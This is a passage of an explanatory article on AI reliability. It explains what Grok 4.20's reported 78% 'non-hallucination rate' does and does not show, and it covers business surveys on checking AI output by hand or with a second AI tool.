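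xAI's Grok 4.20 comes closer to putting several agents inside one product. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, xAI offers developers three versions, one with reasoning, one without and one with multiple agents. The article also reports that Grok 4.20 achieved a record 78% "non-hallucination rate" in a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

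This rate covers only the questions that Grok failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it admitted not knowing instead of making something up. It doesn't mean that 78% of Grok's answers were true. A model with the same rate that answered 400 of 1,000 questions correctly would decline 468 of the other 600 and give false answers to 132. A model that answered 800 correctly and declined half of the rest would have a rate of only 50%, but it would give just 100 false answers.

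The result is also poor evidence for using several agents. The Decoder says that Artificial Analysis measured Grok's general ability with reasoning switched on, but doesn't say which version produced the 78%. Even if it was the multi-agent version, the record comes from comparing Grok with other companies' models. To measure what the agents add, someone would have to run the single-agent and multi-agent versions on the same questions and report both right and false answers.

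### Checking AI with AI at work

Businesses have a practical reason to want automatic checking. In a survey of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, a company that sells finance software, finance teams reported spending 26% of their working week checking AI output. IT Pro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* also reports that 56% of the officers had seen AI give colleagues different answers to the same prompt about the same data. Sampling methods use this kind of disagreement to detect errors, but these teams see it only when two people happen to ask the same question. Only 5% of the officers would send an AI-written financial report to the board without human review.

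Some managers already use a second AI tool as a check. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. Of those surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some said such errors had delayed decisions (36%) or led to customer complaints (35%).

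A survey of this kind can't measure how many errors a second tool catches. Consulting a second tool could have prevented some of those bad decisions or made the leaders more confident in them. A manager who gets the same wrong sales figure from two tools has no reason to look further and would probably remember the check as a success.
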